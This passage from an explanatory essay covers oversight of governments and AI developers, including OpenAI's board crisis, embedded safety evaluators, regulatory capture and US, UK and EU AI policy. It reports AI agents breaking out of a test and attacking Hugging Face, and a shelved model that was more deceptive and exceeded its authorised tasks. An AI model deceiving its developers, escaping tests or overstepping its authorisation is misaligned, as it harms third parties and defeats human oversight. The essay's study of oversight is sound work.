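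The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have questioned how far such ratings can show a worldwide decline. They looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in the past decade. Experts may instead have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers answer that these facts miss subtler damage, and the Hungarian court is a fair example, since it kept sitting and publishing judgments throughout. The bigger problem for measuring speed is that the scores are annual. All nine state takeovers of March 1933 would fall within one year's score, as would everything Trump did to the inspectors general in 2025.

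### Undoing capture in Poland and Hungary

Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took office that December. The coalition could not override a presidential veto, and Duda remained president until August 2025. Tusk's government refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings, which it considered defective because of the disputed judges. Law and Justice had also refused to publish rulings in 2016, with a weaker legal reason. Parliament passed laws to rebuild the Tribunal, but Duda sent them to the Tribunal itself for review, and none had taken effect when he left office. Law and Justice also backed his successor, Karol Nawrocki.

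Banaś's reports had more effect than the Tribunal's old rulings. The new parliament set up an inquiry into the postal election, and in February 2025 prosecutors charged Morawiecki with exceeding his powers, which he denies. The auditors had published their findings almost four years earlier, but those then in power had not wanted to act on them.

Hungary moved much faster. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Orbán, who had been in power for 16 years. It won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats, which gave it the same power to amend the constitution that Fidesz had used. Within about two months Magyar had dismissed the head of the government's control office, and parliament was debating whether to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, according to Pester Lloyd's *Behördenumbau und Ermittlungen gegen ehemalige Regierungsspitzen* (2026). Orbán's government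 had created that office to investigate foreign influence.

Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, and the head of its Constitutional Court, Péter Polt, both owed their posts to Fidesz. In June, after a ruling by the court, Magyar declared that the "deep state" had revolted and demanded that Sulyok leave at once (Czinkóczi, *Magyar Péter*, 2026). Parliament then amended the constitution. Sulyok said he had no choice but to approve the legislation because he respected the letter of the law, and by 19 July, 98 days after the election, he had stepped down (The Irish Times, *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

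Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the removal of Sulyok and Polt perilous but necessary. Magyar had a practical reason to hurry, since some of the European Union money frozen under Orbán would soon expire. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, is more worried. He points out that Fidesz turned 54 per cent of the vote into 68 per cent of the seats in 2022, and that Magyar is now using Fidesz's own methods against it.

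Both concerns are reasonable, but Poland shows the downside of the alternative. Tusk's coalition lacked the votes to change the rules, and more than a year and a half later the disputed Tribunal was still in place. Magyar could remove Orbán's appointees in weeks because two thirds of Hungary's single-chamber parliament can rewrite the constitution in a few days. Unless he makes the constitution harder to amend, the next government with such a majority could remove his appointees just as quickly.

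## AI developers and the bodies that check them, 2023 to 2026

Governments in Hungary, Poland and the United States had to change laws, fill seats or dismiss people to weaken their overseers. But the companies that develop advanced AI set up many of the bodies that check them, and they decide what those bodies may see. The best-known clash between a developer and its overseer took place at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Altman returned within five days, and by then three of the four directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave.

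### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment and capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled this company and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits everyone. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

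Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. Toner gave some in May 2024, saying that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but, if Toner's account is right, depended on him for much of what it knew.

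The directors came under pressure from people who had no vote on the board. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, had learned of the decision only minutes before the public. Two days later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, a new research group at Microsoft. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned.

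The directors gave in on the night of 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive, though not at first as a director. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in 2024.

The directors had weakened their own position by giving the staff no reasons that anyone could check and by appointing two interim chief executives in three days. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. In May, Toner and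 McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

Both accounts can be right. Better preparation might have kept more of the staff on the board's side. But the directors could not have run OpenAI without its employees and Microsoft's computers, even if they had explained themselves well.

### OpenAI after the restructuring

In December 2024 the new board proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control. Musk had already sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding purpose, and in March 2025 federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while the case continued.

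The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence, because they supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and has its headquarters. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, before Musk's case came to trial. At that point the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent.

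The Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to hold back a model. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. When the restructuring took effect, the chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

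The committee also receives reports that the public does not. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is assessing OpenAI's safety tests and will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If there is a dispute over access, Transluce can take it to the committee.

On paper this is stronger than the 2023 arrangement, because two state governments now have written commitments that they can try to enforce. But although the Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, nearly all of its own directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. The staff and investors who forced the old board out have kept all their influence and now have more money at stake.

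### How companies influence regulators

OpenAI's directors gave in to open threats over a few days. Companies usually influence public regulators more slowly and politely. In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a wider definition, in which capture requires that industry influence on policymakers result in a policy that harms the public interest. This excludes failed lobbying and bad laws that companies did not influence.

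Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewees saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
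| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose the United States an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research and supplying its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trains its models |
| Status | 7 | Presenting industry engineers as the only real experts |
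| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Most interviewees feared that rules would be weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three doubted that rules could add much of a barrier when training a model can already cost a billion dollars. Stigler's theory therefore seems to fit AI poorly, at least in early 2024. Several interviewees described a "revolving door" between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticized the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company.

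Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that it was. They note that they did not choose the interviewees at random, looked only at US policy, and deliberately left out industry influence that might help the public. The interviews also predate most AI regulation, so they cannot show how companies behave towards a regulator with real powers.

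In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from the literature and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers breaches and contentious readings of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law.

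The 249 cases show which tactics journalists reported, but not how often those tactics worked. Articles about summits and a disputed law are likely to be full of arguments about regulation, so the method probably makes narrative capture look more dominant than it is. The definition of capture is also looser than the interview study's. Birhane and colleagues count a company's complaint that red tape is holding it back whether or not any official listens. They also count breaches of copyright law, though a company can evade a rule without influencing the people who enforce it.

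Both studies nevertheless found that companies mostly try to shape what officials believe about AI and the need for rules. Both also describe the revolving door between government and industry, and Britain had a new case in 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at the AI company Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science, called this a clear conflict of interest.

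### Safety policies that companies can amend

People interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that companies were setting the agenda by publishing rules for themselves. One of their examples was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Such a policy lists dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards the company will have in place before a model develops them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own versions. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

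In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that the science of measuring dangerous abilities was too uncertain to show clearly when a model had passed a danger threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It replaced the promise with a public safety roadmap and regular "risk reports" that outsiders could review.

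Kaplan's argument has some merit, since one company's pause would leave development to the others. But competition is also the main reason to want such a promise, because it tempts companies to release models too early. An overseer could have checked Anthropic's conduct against the old policy. Under the new one, outsiders have to judge whether the company's reasoning about risk is sound, which is harder and depends far more on what the company shows them.

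In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported on 18 November. The statement accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so the statement is good evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not of agreement about what the company should have done instead.

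### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

For years outside groups mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that the risk depends on a company's procedures as well as on the model, and evaluators outside the company cannot see whether anyone reads the alarms.

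An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access and compared it to bank supervisors working alongside bank staff. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic was the first to name its evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which it published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The six METR staff received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

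The six independent evaluators at Anthropic can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive material (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic did not block it or remove anything from it.

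OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication as well as to redact confidential information.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company, with employee-like access | Redactions of sensitive information; no veto |
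| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, over four months | Redactions; what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own safety tests, over six weeks | Redactions; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Redactions |
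| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms also bar OpenAI from asking Apollo Research to remove something simply because the finding is unfavourable, according to the text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. It takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and had to approve the Transluce staff who would work there.

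Researchers complained that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

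By early December Apollo was dissatisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The restrictions could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models would act against their users.

Restrictions on talking to staff matter more than they may seem to, because an assessor who hears mainly from approved employees could end up in a similar position to OpenAI's directors, who said in 2023 that they had not received candid information from the top. Still, OpenAI was not obliged to admit four outside groups, and Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme even though he thinks the company broke Altman's promise. A developer can also decline a test altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency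 concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the fullest test of an embedded evaluator so far. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models do most of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to supervise.

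METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

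That estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, or its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models are. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called that judgement very uncertain.

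Readers cannot check much of this. METR disclosed at the top of the report that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. White refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). On the same day, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on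 Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that rival developers might learn something. That reason does not apply to a parliamentary committee that keeps the document confidential. The committee could leak it, but Anthropic already accepts that risk with METR's staff.

METR also used its access to dispute how Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up from AI. Its staff could compare the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was only just below two and that it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would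 have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because the safety policy sets thresholds, and a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic comfortably below the relevant one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

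In an earlier review in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion.

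These reviews answer some of the doubts about METR. In September, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it had no authority Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies supply the access and free use of models that the work requires. The fear that such ties would make METR timid looks weaker after November. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent and no law obliges the company to act on METR's findings.

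Auditors normally compare a claim with an agreed standard, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Until one exists, Cotra thinks that outside researchers need to see the evidence and argue over it, and that a trusted evaluator's verdict is no substitute. With the heavily redacted November report, for example, even METR was unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from everyone else.

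### When companies held back

The companies do sometimes hold back their own models. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

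EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next major model until at least January 2027, and that its researchers must now wait 14 days before using newly trained models. Cotra notes that both companies had already reported slowing one stage of training after the summer's incidents.

These decisions cost money, and they count against the view that company safety rules are only for show. OpenAI's case is the stronger evidence because the company gave up a planned release in a very competitive market. It also had commercial reasons for its decision, since customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and the Hugging Face attack had brought political pressure on the whole industry. Managers at the two companies made all of these decisions. Neither the Foundation's committee nor any embedded evaluator is publicly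 known to have forced a developer to hold back a model against its managers' wishes.

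## Governments and the independence of AI oversight, 2025 to 2026

Unlike evaluators working inside Anthropic or OpenAI, many public authorities can force a company to hand over documents, and some can also fine it or take it to court. But governments can dismiss these authorities' leaders, give the authorities different work or pass laws that override them.

| Overseer | Who can remove its leaders | Who can redirect or override it | Position in early December 2026 |
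|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The president, at will | Congress and the courts | Investigating Anthropic and OpenAI |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department | The commerce secretary | Tests models that companies agree to share |
| UK AI Security Institute | The ministry it belongs to | Ministers | Tests models that companies agree to share |
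| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission; EU lawmakers | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August |
| US state attorneys general | Voters, in most states | Congress and the federal courts | Eight sued OpenAI in October, and California did so in November |

The two institutes specialise in testing advanced models but have no power to compel a company and little legal protection. State attorneys general have far less technical expertise, but they can sue, and the president cannot dismiss them.

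### The executive order against state AI laws

In the United States, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress has not passed a general AI law, so the states have written most of the rules. California has enacted more of them since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state.

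On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge these laws in court. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify the laws that the administration considered too burdensome, including any that required models to alter truthful answers. States that kept such laws could lose federal money, including broadband funding, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a national law that would not override state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI.

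The order did not cancel any state law. In Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), Mike Masnick criticised large news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked the states from passing AI laws. An executive order instructs federal officials, so it can affect the states only if judges strike down their laws, Congress passes its own law, or state politicians give way to protect their funding.

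Most states kept regulating AI despite the order. New York's governor signed a law on advanced AI later that December. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

The president's order singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that leads to decisions disfavouring certain groups. Colorado had repealed the law by July 2026, but the administration still named it in a new proposal against state AI laws that month, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Federal pressure cannot be the whole explanation for the repeal, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in August 2025, four months before the order.

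Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI, Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. Such a statement gives the government's view of the law without making it a party to the case. The choice of case was odd, since few state AI laws are likely to be as popular as this one.

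### One national rule or many state rules

Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have repeatedly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing them from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a similar ban to a defence bill failed that winter.

The 2026 proposals offered more in return for overriding state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override those laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

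In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, as *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) noted. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was still no comprehensive federal law in late October. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so negotiations will restart under new leadership.

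Supporters of a single national rule have a good practical argument. A company sells the same model in every state and cannot sensibly train a separate one for Colorado, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for people who have no vote there. Small companies, unlike large ones, cannot afford lawyers in fifty states. A federal agency can also use classified intelligence about cyberattacks and weapons. Some state officials want federal action too. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

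The main argument for state oversight is that the states have actually passed laws. In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described a state as a laboratory that could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. That approach suits AI because nobody yet knows which rules work, and Colorado could drop a law it no longer wanted without changing any other state's. State rules also guard against capture. Since the Supreme Court's decision in June 2026, the president can dismiss the heads of most federal regulators, so a company or a White House that wants a national rule relaxed has to persuade very few people. Under state rules it would have to persuade officials in many capitals, some of whom win votes by opposing it.

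The strength of each argument depends on what Congress offers in exchange. The ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have removed state rules without replacing them. The 2026 Senate draft would create a power to block the release of a dangerous model nationwide, which no state has. But the independence of that power would depend on the independence of the officials who held it. Congress could reduce the risk by setting national minimum standards and letting states go further, as it often does in environmental law.

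### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, without waiting for Congress, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits were separate but coordinated, and accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The attorneys general relied on ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive business practices.

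California followed on 16 November with a suit over the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. No court has ruled on these claims. But California brought the case eleven months after Trump's order, against one of the country's most valuable companies.

The suits show how preemption differs from what Frick did to Bavaria and Baden. Preemption removes a rule and leaves the state's government in office. If Congress overrode SB 53, California's attorney general would keep the job, the staff and the right to go to court. Robert Wagner took control of Baden's police on his first day as commissioner and of its whole government two days later. Preemption also requires either a majority in both chambers of Congress or a court ruling that the state can argue against and appeal.

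A broadly worded preemption law could still weaken the states' role. If it overrode general consumer law for AI products, attorneys general would keep their offices but lose the legal basis for cases like those of October. The wording of a preemption clause therefore matters more for their independence than whether it lasts three years or ten.

### The renamed AI institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

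In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its staff would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also assigned it to examine foreign AI systems for security flaws and to resist what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American companies.

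Neither minister needed a vote to do this, because no statute had created either institute. The British one is part of a government ministry, and the American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. A minister who could change an institute's name and tasks by announcement could also order it to stop testing a particular company's models.

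The British institute reports funding of about £66 million a year, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. Both amounts are small compared with what a leading developer spends on a single model.

Both institutes need the companies' consent for access. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The British governing party promised that year to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Without such rules, a company that skips a test, as Anthropic did in September 2026, risks bad publicity at most.

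This evidence does not justify calling either institute captured. Both governments kept the work on weapons and cyberattacks, which covers some of the gravest dangers, and elected ministers are entitled to set priorities. The concern is that a later minister could easily go further. Both institutes almost entirely lack the four powers of an overseer. Ministers control who runs them, the companies control what the institutes see, and nobody has to act on their findings.

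### The EU AI Office

The European Union gave its overseer, the AI Office, much stronger legal powers. The office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones have also had to assess and reduce serious risks.

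The power to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require changes. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and as a last resort it can take a model off the EU market. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

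In November 2025, under pressure from industry, the Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. The proposal would postpone them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal did not change the start date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so it mattered more to employers and banks than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

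On paper, the AI Office has two of the powers that the British and American institutes lack, access and the means to act on what it finds. Its weak point is independence. The commissioners who would approve a large fine also want AI companies to invest in Europe, and they negotiate trade with Washington. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. He cannot dismiss anyone at the AI Office, but he can use tariffs to put pressure on the commissioners it answers to.

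### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the best-documented clash of 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for limiting how the government could use its AI model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

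These bans were a weak check on the Pentagon. They existed only in the contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what military users asked Claude to do, so it probably would not have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two bans, one concerning autonomous weapons and the other surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

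Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

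Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies moved to cut off Claude within hours, and others followed over the next week. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" about the draft contract.

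Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The first law, from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who provisionally blocked it in late March. The second law, from 2018, sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

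On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the constitution's protection of free speech by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The military's case rested on a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once it was in use, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures, and nothing in the record showed that he had. The law also gave him no authority to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

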